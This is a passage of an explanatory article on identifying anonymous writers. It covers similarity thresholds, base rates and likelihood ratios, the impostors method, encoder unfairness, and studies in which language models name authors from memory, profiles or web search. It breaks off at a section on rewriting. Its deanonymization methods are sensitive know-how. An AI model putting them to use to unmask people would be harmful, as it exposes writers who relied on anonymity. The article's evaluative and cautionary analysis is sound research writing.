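Elapsed time protects the author of a single comment more than the owner of a long-running account. Someone who posted one anonymous comment in 2012 may write differently now, which would make the comment harder to match if an investigator has only their recent signed work. An account active since 2012 has comments from every year, so some will be close in date to almost anything its owner has signed.

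## When does a high similarity score justify naming someone?

A high score alone doesn't justify naming someone, because the chance that the person wrote the text also depends on how many other people could have written it and how often people who didn't write it score as high.

### How many innocent people match

The best verifier in Huang and colleagues' AuthBench test had an equal error rate of 7.6%. At the threshold that gives this rate, it accepts 92.4% of same-author pairs and wrongly accepts 7.6% of different-author pairs. Suppose an investigator runs it on 10,000 candidates, one of whom wrote the anonymous text. It would flag about 760 people who didn't write the text (0.076 × 9,999) and have a 92.4% chance of flagging the author. A flagged person would therefore have about a 0.12% chance of being the author, or 1 in 820.

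In general, if the verifier accepts a share *h* of true matches and a share *f* of false ones, and there are *N* equally likely candidates, the chance that a flagged person is the author is

$$\frac{h}{h+f\,(N-1)}$$

The flagged person is more likely than not to be the author only if the false-match rate *f* is below *h*/(*N* − 1). With 10,000 candidates, that is about 1 in 10,000. For the flagged person to be the author 95% of the time, the rate would have to be about 1 in 200,000.

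Other evidence can change the answer by shrinking the pool of candidates. If the anonymous text quotes a memo that only ten people received, the same verifier flags an average of 0.7 innocent people, and a flagged person is the author 57% of the time.

| Candidates | Innocent people flagged, on average | Chance that a flagged person is the author |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.08 | 92% |
| 10 | 0.7 | 57% |
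| 100 | 7.5 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 76 | 1.2% |
| 10,000 | 760 | 0.12% |

Even these figures may be too favourable, because most of AuthBench's different-author pairs are probably in two different languages, which makes them easy to tell apart. If all the false matches came from the other 13% or so, the false-match rate among people who write in the same language would be 58%, and a flagged person in a pool of ten would be the author only 15% of the time.

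An investigator would normally look at the top-ranked person rather than everyone above a threshold. This helps because the true author tends to outscore most of the false matches. In the large Reddit search, LUAR ranked the right user first in about 55% to 70% of cases, but the right user was always among the candidates. If there is only a one-in-three chance that the author is among the candidates, the top-ranked person is right about 18% to 23% of the time.

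### Twelve suspects for Satoshi Nakamoto

In April 2026, the New York Times named Adam Back, a British computer scientist, as the person most likely to be Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor. Back denies it. For the investigation, a stylometry expert compared papers by 12 suspects with the white paper that introduced Bitcoin. According to a passage of the article quoted in Protos' *Are we done Finding Satoshi?*, Back was the closest match, but Hal Finney, the cryptographer who received the first bitcoin from Satoshi, was a very close second, and the expert considered the result inconclusive.

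One of the 12 suspects had to rank first, so ranking first is weak evidence by itself. When two suspects score almost the same, the scores give almost no reason to prefer either, however high they are. The comparison also cannot show that the author is one of the 12.

The reporter, John Carreyrou, also analysed 134,308 posts from three mailing lists of the Cypherpunks, a group interested in cryptography and privacy. According to the cryptocurrency news site Unchained, three separate writing analyses put Back closest to Satoshi. Back shared 67 of the 325 distinct hyphenation errors in Satoshi's writing, nearly twice as many as the next suspect. That is better evidence than the white paper comparison because the runner-up is far behind. But someone who posts more has more chances to make any given error, so the counts mean little without adjusting for how much each suspect wrote. Back and Satoshi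 also both used the phrase "partial pre-image", but this is a technical term in cryptography and may reflect shared expertise.

Earlier attempts to name Satoshi went badly. Fortune (2026) reports that Newsweek named Dorian Nakamoto in 2014, and that an HBO documentary wrongly named a little-known Canadian software developer in 2024.

### Setting a threshold on comparable texts

An analyst can collect texts by known authors that resemble the case texts in language, length, genre and date, and use them to estimate how often two different people's writing scores as a match. The analyst computes the cosine similarity for many pairs of texts by different authors and sets the threshold at a value that very few pairs exceed.

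To show with 95% confidence that false matches are as rare as 1 in 10,000, an analyst needs to test about 30,000 independent pairs without finding a single false match. This is because the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* after *n* independent pairs with no false match. Pairing 250 people with one another gives 31,125 pairs, but these are not independent, because one person with an unremarkable style can cause many false matches.

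A threshold also stops working when the sample size or type of text changes. In Sawant's test on blogs, texts by different people got higher similarity scores on average as the samples grew, so a threshold set on single posts would be too low for samples of five posts. Ghatpande and colleagues expect real cases to involve different types of text, such as an email and social media posts, and want researchers to test systems under those conditions.

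One threshold may not suit every query, even when the texts are comparable. In the earlier example, the true author scored 0.90 and the best wrong candidate 0.85 for one query. For another, they scored 0.60 and 0.50. The analyst can correct for this by measuring each score against a background population. Suppose texts by unrelated people have an average cosine of 0.70 with the first query and 0.40 with the second, both with a standard deviation of 0.05. Both true authors are then four standard deviations above average, while the wrong candidates are three and two above. A cut-off of 3.5 standard deviations accepts both true authors and rejects both wrong candidates.

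### The impostors method

The best-known way to use a background population is the impostors method, which Koppel and Winter published in 2014. It compares the anonymous text with a suspect's known writing and with writing by other people, the impostors. Each round uses a new random subset of the features, and the suspect has to be the closest match in enough rounds. Koppel and colleagues used much the same procedure when they mixed one blog post with 25 by other people. According to Nini and colleagues, the method grew out of unmasking, the technique used to test *The House of the Seven Gables*.

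Koppel and Winter measured similarity with the min-max score. For each feature, the program takes the smaller and the larger of the two texts' values, and divides the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones:

$$\text{minmax}(a,b)=\frac{\sum_i \min(a_i,b_i)}{\sum_i \max(a_i,b_i)}$$

For example, if two texts have the values (3, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 1), the score is (2 + 1 + 0)/(3 + 2 + 1) = 0.5. Identical texts score 1.

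Variants of the impostors method won the PAN contests in 2013 and 2014, and Koppel and Winter showed that it can work on texts as short as 500 words. Nini and colleagues list four drawbacks: results vary from run to run because of the method's random choices, it is slow, its results are hard to interpret, and the impostors have to come from the same genre as the texts in the case.

Nini and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which Halvani tried to verify who wrote chat logs by comparing them with texts by other people, called impostors. Accuracy was 92% when the impostors were also chat logs, 74% when they were blogs, and 54% when they were business emails or academic articles, where guessing would give about 50%. This is probably because any two chat logs resemble each other more than either resembles a business email, so a candidate who did not write the disputed chat log can still match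 it better than the impostors do. Koppel and Winter found that about 200 impostors from web searches could make up for a lack of genre control, but Halvani's results suggest that an analyst should not rely on this.

The choice of impostors matters within a genre too. Wang describes a 2017 study by Potha and Stamatatos, who chose the impostors most similar to the suspect's writing and scored the suspect by rank. On mixed-genre sets of texts, the AUC rose from 0.66 to 0.84 in Greek and from 0.79 to 0.85 in Spanish, but fell slightly in English.

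The method did badly in PAN's 2019 contest, where the known and anonymous stories came from different fandoms and the true author could be missing. Its F1, averaged over the candidate authors, was 0.395, compared with 0.545 for a standard classifier and 0.533 for a method based on file compression.

### Leaving hard cases unanswered

A system can also name someone only when the evidence is strong. Koppel and colleagues raised precision to 93% this way, and Narayanan and colleagues raised it to over 80%, but both identified fewer authors as a result. A similar filter may work for language models, since Iyyer found that a model's stated familiarity with a writer predicts whether it can identify them.

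Those precision figures come from searches in which the true author was always a candidate. In 1,000 such searches, Koppel and colleagues' program named someone 422 times and was right 393 times, a precision of 93%. Suppose an investigator also submits 9,000 texts by people outside the candidate pool, and the program names someone for 5% of them. That adds 450 wrong names, and precision falls to 45%. Published precision figures should therefore be accompanied by how often the system names someone when the true author is absent.

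Some verifiers have a separate check that returns "undecidable" when a text looks unlike the training data. Wang mentions one such system, whose AUC rose from 0.97 in PAN's 2020 contest to 0.99 in the harder 2021 contest. But its developers also changed other things, and the two tasks differed, so the check may not explain the improvement.

### Prior odds and likelihood ratios

Forensic scientists increasingly report a likelihood ratio (LR) instead of saying that two samples match. The LRs calculated from cosines for the pairs of Japanese blog posts are examples. According to Ghatpande and colleagues, supporters of this approach include the Royal Statistical Society and the Forensic Science Regulator for England and Wales. The expert reports how strong the evidence is, and the judge or jury combines that with everything else they know.

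Bayes' theorem gives the rule for combining them:

$$\text{posterior odds}=\text{prior odds}\times\mathrm{LR}$$

The prior odds are the odds that the suspect wrote the text, estimated before considering the writing style. The posterior odds take the style into account.

In Ghatpande and colleagues' best system, the geometric mean of the likelihood ratio (LR) for two posts by the same Japanese blogger was about 77. If ten people are equally likely to have written a text, the prior odds for each are 1 to 9. An LR of 77 raises them to 77 to 9, a probability of 90%. With 10,000 equally likely candidates, the posterior odds are 77 to 9,999, a probability of 0.8%. An LR of 77 makes a candidate more likely than not to be the author only if the pool has fewer than 78 people.

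If there is also a 20% chance that the author is someone outside the ten, each suspect starts at 8% instead of 10%, and the same likelihood ratio gives a probability of 87%. This drop is small, so a short list can be useful even when it may be incomplete.

The false-match rate of 1 in 10,000 has a counterpart here. In a perfectly calibrated system, at most one stranger in *k* gets an LR of *k* or more. The reason is that the average LR among different-author pairs is exactly 1:

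$$\sum_E P(E\mid\text{different})\,\frac{P(E\mid\text{same})}{P(E\mid\text{different})}=\sum_E P(E\mid\text{same})=1$$

The likelihood ratio (LR) is how many times more probable a similarity score is if one person wrote both texts than if two people did. Across pairs of texts by different people, a correctly calculated LR averages 1, so at most 1/*k* of those pairs can have an LR of *k* or more. A search of 10,000 people could therefore turn up to 130 strangers on average with an LR of 77 or more, and picking out one person from that many takes an LR of about 10,000.

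Investigators can easily count the same evidence twice. If they find a suspect by searching 10,000 people for a similar style, the prior odds are 1 to 9,999. They can't raise those odds to 1 to 9 on the grounds that the suspect is one of the ten best matches, and then also apply the likelihood ratio from the same comparison. The same error can occur with topic. An employer might limit the suspects to one department because a complaint concerns that department, then use an encoder that gives those employees higher scores for writing about their department's work.

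### Combining classical features with embeddings

An analyst with several scores for one pair of texts could convert each to an LR and multiply them, but only if the scores are independent. Scores from the same two texts usually aren't. Ghatpande and colleagues therefore fitted a weight for each score, using pairs whose authorship they knew, so that overlapping scores would not count in full:

$$\ln\mathrm{LR}=\alpha+\beta_1 s_1+\beta_2 s_2+\dots+\beta_n s_n$$

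They had five systems based on counts, such as pairs of characters, function words and characters before a comma, and two RoBERTa encoders, one reading words and the other single characters. They compared the systems by the log-likelihood-ratio cost, which averages a penalty over same-author (SA) and different-author (DA) pairs:

$$C_{llr}=\frac12\left(\frac{1}{N_{SA}}\sum_i\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{1}{\mathrm{LR}_i}\right)+\frac{1}{N_{DA}}\sum_j\log_2(1+\mathrm{LR}_j)\right)$$

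The measure penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A likelihood ratio (LR) of 65 for a false match adds a penalty of 6.0, while an LR of 77 for a true match adds only 0.02. A system that always gives an LR of 1, which provides no information, scores 1.

| System | Cost (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Best count-based system (pairs of characters) | 0.471 |
| Best combination of count-based systems | 0.440 |
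| Best embedding system (words) | 0.388 |
| Both embedding systems | 0.362 |
| Pairs of characters and word embeddings | 0.346 |
| Best combination overall (three count-based, two embedding) | 0.325 |

Adding a simple count of character pairs to the word embeddings helped more than adding the second encoder, perhaps partly because the second encoder could process only about half of each post. The count-based scores also account for how common a style is, which cosine similarity does not, so they may add information the embeddings lack. Adding further systems made little difference, and all seven together did slightly worse than the best five.

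The best combination had an equal error rate of 9.3%. The highest likelihood ratio (LR) it gave to two posts by different people was about 65, and the lowest it gave to two posts by the same person was about 1/250. An LR of 65 would make an innocent person in a pool of ten look 88% likely to be the author.

Very large LRs are also suspect. The combined system gave an LR of about 10<sup>28</sup> to one true match, a pair of posts whose writer put commas one after another throughout. Ghatpande and colleagues call this LR implausibly large because it exceeds typical values for DNA. The count-based systems alone gave LRs as high as about 10<sup>62</sup>. No test on 2,287 bloggers can show that a coincidence is that rare, so a forensic report should cap the LR at a value the test data can support.

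### Why some people match more often than others

Calculations with a single false-match rate treat all innocent people alike. Alipoormolabashi and colleagues tested whether the risk is equal, using five encoders on three sets of authors: Reddit users, bloggers and fan fiction writers. Under a random ordering, each of *N<sub>h</sub>* candidates should reach the top *k* about *E<sub>k</sub>* = *kN<sub>q</sub>*/*N<sub>h</sub>* times in *N<sub>q</sub>* queries. The researchers counted how often each candidate *j* actually did so, *c<sub>j</sub>*, and added up the excess:

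$$\mathrm{MAUI}_k=\frac{\sum_j\max(0,\ c_j-E_k)}{k\,(N_q-E_k)}$$

The Misattribution Unfairness Index is 0 if nobody appears in the top *k* places more often than expected, and 1 if the same *k* people fill those places every time. For example, with 100 candidates, 50 queries and *k* = 2, each person is expected to appear once. If 50 people appear twice each and the others never appear, the index is 50/98, or 0.51.

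The table gives the index for the top ten and how many times more often than expected the worst-affected person appeared there. The columns are not directly comparable because the number of queries per candidate differs between the three collections.

| Encoder | Index, Reddit | Index, blogs | Index, fan fiction | Worst-affected Reddit user | Worst-affected blogger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 39 times | 22 times |
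| MPNet, trained on Reddit authors | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 12 times | 10 times |
| StyleDistance | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 8 times | 7 times |
| LUAR | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 10 times | 10 times |
| CISR | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 4.5 times | 4 times |

An accurate encoder can still be unfair. LUAR was the best at finding bloggers but the second most unfair to them, and 821 of the 9,000 bloggers appeared in its top ten more than twice as often as expected. CISR was the fairest encoder on all three collections and the worst at finding authors. The multiples in the table are slightly too low because the researchers rounded the expected count up to a whole number.

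The people at highest risk are those near the centroid, the average of all the candidates' vectors, and simple algebra explains why. Suppose all vectors have length 1, and let *m* be the average of the query vectors *q<sub>i</sub>*. The average cosine between a candidate's vector *a* and the queries is then

$$\frac1Q\sum_{i=1}^{Q} a\cdot q_i=a\cdot m=\|m\|\cos(a,m)$$

A candidate's average score is therefore proportional to their cosine with the mean query vector, *m*, which points close to the centre of the candidates when the investigator draws both from the same population. If *m* has length 0.63, a person whose cosine with it is 0.9 averages 0.57 against random queries, and a person at 0.5 averages 0.32. This difference would disappear only if *m* were zero, as it would be if the vectors were spread evenly in all directions.

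People with an ordinary style, near the centre of the embedding space, are more likely to be wrongly suspected of writing other people's texts and harder to find when they are the true author. The absolute risk of false suspicion is small in a huge pool. LUAR's worst-affected Reddit user reached the top ten in fewer than 40 of 25,000 searches. But in a pool of ten colleagues, the person with the most ordinary style may often rank first for texts they didn't write.

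Alipoormolabashi and colleagues acknowledge that a random ordering is an imperfect standard of fairness. Someone who shares a regional dialect with the true author is bound to rank higher, which helps find the author. But the researchers argue that this can be unfair in a criminal case because it would bring suspicion on everyone who writes that dialect. They did not study the authors' demographics, so their results do not show which groups face the greatest risk.

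Before naming a suspect, an investigator can run the same search on several hundred similar texts that the suspect did not write and count how often the suspect still ranks first.

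## Are language models better than embeddings at identifying authors?

Language models do better when a text contains facts about its writer, or when the writer has published so much that the model can already recognise them. Embeddings are better for identifying an obscure person who has left some signed writing. The size of each advantage is uncertain, because the two largest studies of language models did not run LUAR or any other authorship encoder on the same texts.

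An investigator can look for an author in three ways:

| Route | What the system uses | What the investigator needs | Who is easiest to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching style vectors | Manner of writing, and often subject | Signed writing by each candidate | People with distinctive habits |
| Matching facts | Details such as job, city and hobbies | A profile of each candidate, or a web search | People who reveal a lot about themselves |
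| Recall | Whatever the model learned in training | Only the anonymous text | People who have published a lot online |

LUAR's vectors reflect a person's interests as well as their style, and a language model that names someone from memory may likewise use a job title, a turn of phrase or both.

### Matching facts about a person

Lermen and colleagues built a system that matches people by what they reveal about themselves. A language model reads someone's posts and writes a profile of details such as their profession, home town and interests. An embedding model turns each profile into a vector, and the system finds the candidates with the highest cosine similarity. Another language model reads this shortlist and picks the most likely match, or none. The system then ranks the matches by confidence so it can drop the doubtful ones.

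The search step works as it does with LUAR, but the vectors represent the profile's content, not the person's writing style. For Reddit users, the model was instructed to leave out common traits such as an informal or sarcastic tone.

The researchers tested the system on three datasets for which they knew the right answers:

- **LinkedIn to Hacker News.** They found 987 people who had put a link to their LinkedIn page in their profile on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the Hacker News side, then searched for each person among about 89,000 users.
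- **Film forums.** They took 9,781 Reddit users who wrote about films in the largest film forum and in at least one of five smaller ones. The system had to match the two halves using only the films each person discussed, their opinions of them and the dates.
- **Before and after.** They split the comments of 5,000 Reddit users into an earlier and a later part, with a year's gap between them and at least 100 comments on each side. They added 5,000 other users as wrong candidates.

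The table shows the share of people the system identified at a threshold where 99% of the names it gave were right. The older method compares lists of attributes, such as employers, films or forums, and gives more weight to rare attributes. It comes from a 2008 study that linked anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews.

| Dataset | Candidates | Language-model system | Older method |
|---|---|---|---|
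| LinkedIn to Hacker News | 89,000 | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Film forums | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |
| Before and after | 10,000 | About a third | Close to 0% |

At a looser threshold of 90% precision, the system found up to 68% of people, while the older method found almost none. It reached that figure on the Hacker News data with 1,000 candidates, and found 55% with all 89,000. For 987 people, 55% means about 543 right names and 60 wrong ones. The embedding search alone found only 26%, so much of the result came from the language model that read the shortlist.

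The film result shows that the method depends heavily on shared facts. At 90% precision, the system found 3.1% of users who had mentioned only one film in both places, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

The older method used for comparison was designed for structured data such as ratings, so the result does not show that language models beat style embeddings. An authorship encoder would be a much stronger baseline. One such encoder, LUAR, ranked the right Reddit user first in 55% to 70% of searches, with even more candidates and only 16 comments on each side. However, its test had no year's gap between the two sets of comments and no limit on wrong identifications.

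The test subjects were also easier to find than most people who want to stay hidden. Someone who links to LinkedIn from a forum profile isn't trying to be anonymous, and two halves of one account are more alike than a main account and a secret one. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge both points but argue that wrong guesses should be no more common on truly anonymous accounts, so precision should hold up even if the method finds fewer people.

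They also estimate that the system would find at least 9% of people at 90% precision even if only one query in 10,000 had a match among the candidates. That estimate relies on a test with no false matches among 5,000 people who had no true match, but 5,000 people are too few to rule out an error rate that would make most of the system's identifications wrong.

### People who really were anonymous

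The same researchers gave a language model access to web search and asked it to identify 338 Hacker News users from edited profiles. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and each profile cost $1 to $4. In smaller sets of Reddit users, it identified 13 of 25 academics and 9 of 36 people who had discussed their careers.

They also tried it on people who had been promised some anonymity. Anthropic had published 125 partly redacted interviews with scientists about how they use AI, and 33 of the scientists talked about their past research. The researchers judged that the system identified 9 of the 33 and gave the wrong name for 2 others. In an earlier study by Tianshi Li, a similar approach identified 6 of 24. This is the most realistic evidence that language models can identify people from the facts they mention, but the researchers checked the matches by hand against public information, and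 the scientists did not confirm them.

The interviews are also unusual because a description of a research project can point to a published paper. Ordinary posts usually narrow down the possible writers more gradually. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) measures this by using a system called AutoProfiler to infer a Reddit user's personal attributes, then counting how many LinkedIn profiles still fit. The more of a user's posts the system read, the more attributes it inferred and the greater the risk of identification. Attributes inferred by simpler methods left far more profiles, so the result depended on the method as well as the users.

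### Naming an author from memory

A language model can sometimes name an author without candidates, profiles or web search. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave five models a single text and asked who wrote it. Iyyer, cited earlier on the same results, co-wrote the paper, so the two sources are not independent evidence.

The table shows how often Anthropic's two models named the right author. Claude Fable 5.2 was the best of the five models on every kind of text. It was released in November 2026, about seven weeks after Claude Opus 5.5.

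| Texts | Number | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished reviews for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference | 15,136 | 55.5% | 48.8% |
| Other unpublished reviews, by six people | 398 | 56.0% | 41.2% |
| Published reviews from 47 journals | 1,559 | 21.4% | 15.2% |
| New papers on language processing (any co-author counts) | 120 | 46.2% | 34.7% |
| Short stories and novel excerpts | 206 | 32.0% | 19.9% |
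| Reddit comments (the answer is a username) | 1,258 | 31.1% | 16.8% |

Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text, flagged about half of the published journal reviews as probably written by AI. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 39% of the rest. On the 90 reviews from the Nature family of journals, whose reviewers are often prominent, it named 78%.

A list of possible authors makes identification much more accurate. ICML publishes the names of most of its reviewers, and Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 this list of 3,672 names for a sample of 2,000 reviews. Its accuracy rose from 55.4% to 76.1%. Some reviewers had opted out of the list, so only 84.1% of the reviews were by someone on it. Fable 5.2 was right about 90% of the time on those reviews.

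The Reddit result needs more caution because every comment had at least 200 words, while the average Reddit comment has about 30. The comments also came from the accounts' usual forums, so the test shows that a model can recognise an established account from a new comment, but not that it can link a throwaway account to someone's main account, or either one to a legal name. Accuracy also varied by forum, from 79% in a C++ programming forum to 13% in an anthropology forum. The researchers suggest this may be because AI companies train on more text from programming forums.

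Active users also raise the average. Fable 5.2 identified 26% of the 860 users at least once. It correctly attributed 2% of comments by people who had not posted in the forum in the previous year and 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times.

### Could the models have seen the answers?

A model could score well simply by having seen the same texts with their authors' names during training. The researchers took several steps to prevent this:

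- The ICML reviews sat in a private conference system, and nobody had published them or revealed who wrote which one. Hal Daumé III, who co-chaired the conference's programme and is one of the researchers, ran those tests alone. The AI companies received only the text of each review.
- The researchers collected the public texts after Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September 2026. Fable 5.2 came out later, but its training data end in June 2026.
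- They removed bylines, author biographies, acknowledgements and similar clues from the texts.
- They gave the models no web access. They also avoided applications that pass along details about the account holder, because in an early run one such application had supplied the account owner's email address, and the model quoted it when asked who had written a text.

These steps make it very unlikely that the models had memorised the answers. However, the writers were not new to the models. Fable 5.2 could have learned about an ICML reviewer from years of papers, blog posts and talks, then recognised the same person in a review. If so, recall can overcome a change of genre that embedding systems handle badly. An investigator using LUAR would need other writing by each reviewer to compare with the review, and would usually have only papers, which follow very different conventions.

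### Familiarity

Desai and colleagues also gave each model only a person's name or username and asked it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. They averaged two ratings.

These ratings predicted success well. Fable 5.2 made five attempts at each Reddit comment. It got all five right for 92.7% of the 96 comments by the 39 most familiar users, but for only 0.4% of the 281 comments by completely unfamiliar users. On the ICML reviews, it named the right person for 76% of the reviews by people it rated 3 and for none of the reviews by people it rated 0.

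Familiarity also predicted identification better than public measures of activity did. Opus 5.5's familiarity ratings separated the Reddit accounts it could identify from those it could not with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the number of recent posts. For ICML reviewers, the researchers counted how often a person's name appeared near the name of a machine learning conference in a public collection of training text. This count had a correlation of 0.31 with Fable 5.2's success, compared with 0.13 for the number of papers the person had written and 0.11 for citations.

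Fable 5.2 also identified fiction writers more often when they had more ratings on Goodreads, a site where readers rate books. It named the author of 4% of stories by writers with no Goodreads profile, 50% of those by writers with 1,000 to 10,000 ratings, and all 34 by writers with more than 10,000.

More computation helps a model identify people it has learned only a little about. In a smaller test, Fable 5.2's accuracy on slightly familiar Reddit users rose from 8% at its lowest reasoning setting to 38% at its highest. Accuracy rose from 0% to about 8% for unfamiliar users and stayed near 90% for very familiar ones. A rating of 0 therefore doesn't guarantee anonymity, and a later model may have learned more about the same person.

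Writers can get a rough idea of their exposure by asking a model this question about their own name or username, without submitting anything they wrote anonymously. An investigator who doesn't know the writer's name can use the model's stated confidence instead. On the public texts, Fable 5.2 gave a confidence of at least 25% for a quarter of its answers. Those answers were right 87% of the time and included about four-fifths of all its right answers. Only 0.3% of its answers named the wrong person with a confidence of 80% or more.

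Opus 5.5's confidence was nearly as informative, and 76% of its answers at the same confidence level were right. Models from other companies were less reliable. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol were right about half the time when they gave a confidence of at least 25%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model whose weights are public, gave an average confidence of 43% and was right 5% of the time.

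The models may have learned something like a profile of a person's writing. The researchers asked Opus 5.5 to write comments in the style of particular Reddit accounts, given only the username and the forum. The model later attributed at least one of its own imitations to the right account for 45% of the accounts that it rated familiar and had identified from real comments, and for none of the accounts that it neither rated familiar nor had identified. The same model wrote and judged the imitations, so the result doesn't show that they would fool a human reader.

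Models seldom refuse to name an author. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused for fewer than 2% of texts when the researchers used the companies' APIs. When they used Anthropic's coding application, Fable 5.2 gave no answer for about a quarter of the Reddit comments, which suggests that developers could make refusals more common. Having another model rewrite the text lowered accuracy, but only partly.

### Does recall depend on content or style?

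Some journal reviewers give an obvious clue to their identity by recommending their own papers. Fable 5.2 named 80% of the reviewers who cited their own work and 17% of those who did not. But only 106 of the 1,559 reviews contained such a citation, so self-citation explains a small part of the overall result.

Knowing who works on a topic isn't enough to identify an author either. Desai and colleagues took 34 papers that Pangram judged to be human-written and gave Opus 5.5 different amounts of information about each. It named one of the authors for 12% of papers when given five keywords, 53% when given the title and abstract, and 76% when given the full text. The full text also contains citations and technical detail, so style doesn't explain all of the gain from 53% to 76%.

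The same check gives a clearer answer on journal reviews. Opus 5.5 identified the reviewer 2% of the time when given only the title and abstract of the reviewed paper, and 28% of the time when given the review. The paper's subject is little help in identifying the reviewer, so the model must be relying on what the reviewer wrote.

The models' explanations mention both content and style. When Fable 5.2 identified Joyce Carol Oates as the writer of a new story in the New Yorker, it cited the theme, sentence fragments without subjects, sentences that begin with "For", and menacing speech without quotation marks. For a signed review of a paper on economic growth and happiness, it cited the reviewer's description of their own field, a specialist argument, British spelling and slightly non-native grammar.

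These explanations are mostly factually accurate. In a sample of 2,000 ICML reviews, an automated check with web search supported 95.9% of the 5,414 claims it could assess. This does not show that the stated clues caused the model to choose the name.

Answers were right more often when the explanation cited technical reasoning or earlier research, and wrong more often when it focused on the review's format. The correlation between mentioning structure and being right was −0.36. This may be because content is the stronger clue, or because a model describes the format when a review contains nothing distinctive.

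### What embeddings still do better

A language model can't identify authors from memory if they are missing from its training data, as are most people who write only email, school essays or a few forum posts. An embedding system needs only samples of their writing, published or not.

In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested this on ordinary people's conversations with chatbots. Some services pass a user's messages to an AI company without revealing who sent them. The researchers asked whether the company could still recognise a user by comparing the anonymous messages with earlier conversations from a registered account.

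They used a general-purpose embedding model from Google and matched each anonymous conversation to the nearest known one, or to the nearest centre of a user's known conversations. They set a threshold that wrongly matched 10% of the people who had no earlier conversations on file. At that threshold, they correctly linked at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of users in a dataset of programmers using AI coding tools, and for up to 10% of users in a much larger dataset of general chatbot use.

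The programmers' result is less reliable than it looks, because only about 30 users in the test had earlier conversations. They probably also kept returning to the same projects, which a general-purpose embedding can detect regardless of style. The general dataset is more typical. Its conversations contain a median of only 45 words from the user, and random guessing would have succeeded for at most 1% of users. The users were not famous, and the system needed no information about them beyond their earlier messages.

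Language models can also use writing samples if the operator puts them in the prompt. *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (Habib, Adewumi and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models on choosing the author of a blog post from a short list. The models received only labels such as "author 1" and no samples, so they had no information about how each candidate writes. The best model was right 43% of the time with three candidates and 8% with fifteen, close to the 33% and 7% expected from guessing.

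Adding a sample of each candidate's writing, or a description of their style, improved the results, but cosine matching did best. The researchers used LISA, an encoder that outputs 768 numbers, each the estimated probability that a text has a named trait, such as simple language or a negative tone. Their main test involved only ten bloggers, so a few posts could change how the methods ranked.

Larger language models use samples much better. Habib and colleagues describe a 2024 study on the same kind of task in which GPT-4 had a weighted F1 score of 84%, compared with 31% for GPT-3.5 and 11% for the open model Mistral. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) reports about 85% accuracy for a method based on Llama 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. The method was tested on film reviews and blogs, choosing among ten authors with one sample from each. A current frontier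 model would probably do better still, so embeddings may no longer have an advantage when the list of suspects is short.

The advantage is clearer with a long list of candidates, because a language model would have to read a sample from each one for every query. Embeddings also give the same score every time. When Desai and colleagues ran Fable 5.2 five times on each Reddit comment, overall accuracy stayed between 29.9% and 31.1%, but the model gave the same name in all five runs for only about a third of the comments. Most changes were from one wrong name to another. An expert defending a result in court would find a fixed score easier to explain and test.

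### Combining the two

The most common combination uses embeddings to make a shortlist and a language model to read it. This doubled the share of Hacker News users that Lermen and colleagues identified at 90% precision, but their embeddings represented facts rather than style. SADIRI-v2, which uses authorship embeddings, gained less from its second stage. Pham and colleagues also tried having language models reorder their matches, but saw no improvement in early tests.

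Another approach gives the language model measurements of style. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) describes a system in which ordinary software computes some features of two texts and a language model summarizes each writer's style. The model then uses the features and summaries to judge whether the same person wrote both texts. Readers can check the measured features, so the comparison is easier to inspect than a cosine between two embeddings, which the paper uses as one of its baselines.

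An analyst can also combine scores from several systems. In the Japanese blog tests, adding counts of character pairs to neural embeddings improved the results, and Ghatpande and colleagues cite similar gains by Kanda and colleagues from combining language-model scores with stylometric ones. Combining scores helps only if the systems make different mistakes. Abbas (2025), in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content*, found such a difference on the related task of telling human-written continuations from machine-written ones, where GPT-4o did better on fiction and academic prose and style embeddings did better on speech and scripts. The test had only 600 examples and did not involve identifying individual authors.

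Combining facts and style could help identify a writer who reveals few personal details but has strong stylistic habits, or one who reveals many details but has a less distinctive style. Lermen and colleagues suggest this as future work. But if the language model and the embedding both respond to the same subject matter, their agreement adds little evidence of authorship.

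## Can rewriting a text hide its author?

Rewriting a text can hide its author from a system that recognises writing style, but it mostly preserves the subject matter and personal facts. How well it works therefore depends on which features of the text the investigator's system uses and whether the candidates write about different subjects.

### What a rewrite has to change

A rewritten text can still resemble its author's known writing and be safe from a ranking, as long as other candidates resemble it more.

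A simplified encoder shows when this happens. Suppose one block of numbers in each vector reflects style, another reflects subject, and the two blocks count equally. The cosine of a query *q* and a candidate *a* is then the average of the style cosine *s* and the subject cosine *t*:

$$\cos(q,a)=\frac{s+t}{2}$$

Now an AI assistant rewrites the query in its own standard style. The style cosine with the true author falls from 0.9 to 0.1, and the style cosine with another candidate falls from 0.5 to 0.3. The subject cosines stay the same.

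| Candidates | Person | Subject cosine | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists with separate beats | True author | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| | Other candidate | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Bloggers with overlapping subjects | True author | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| | Other candidate | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

The rewrite is equally thorough for the journalist and the blogger, but only the journalist still ranks first. Real encoders do not separate style and subject this neatly.

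### From grammar correction to a full rewrite

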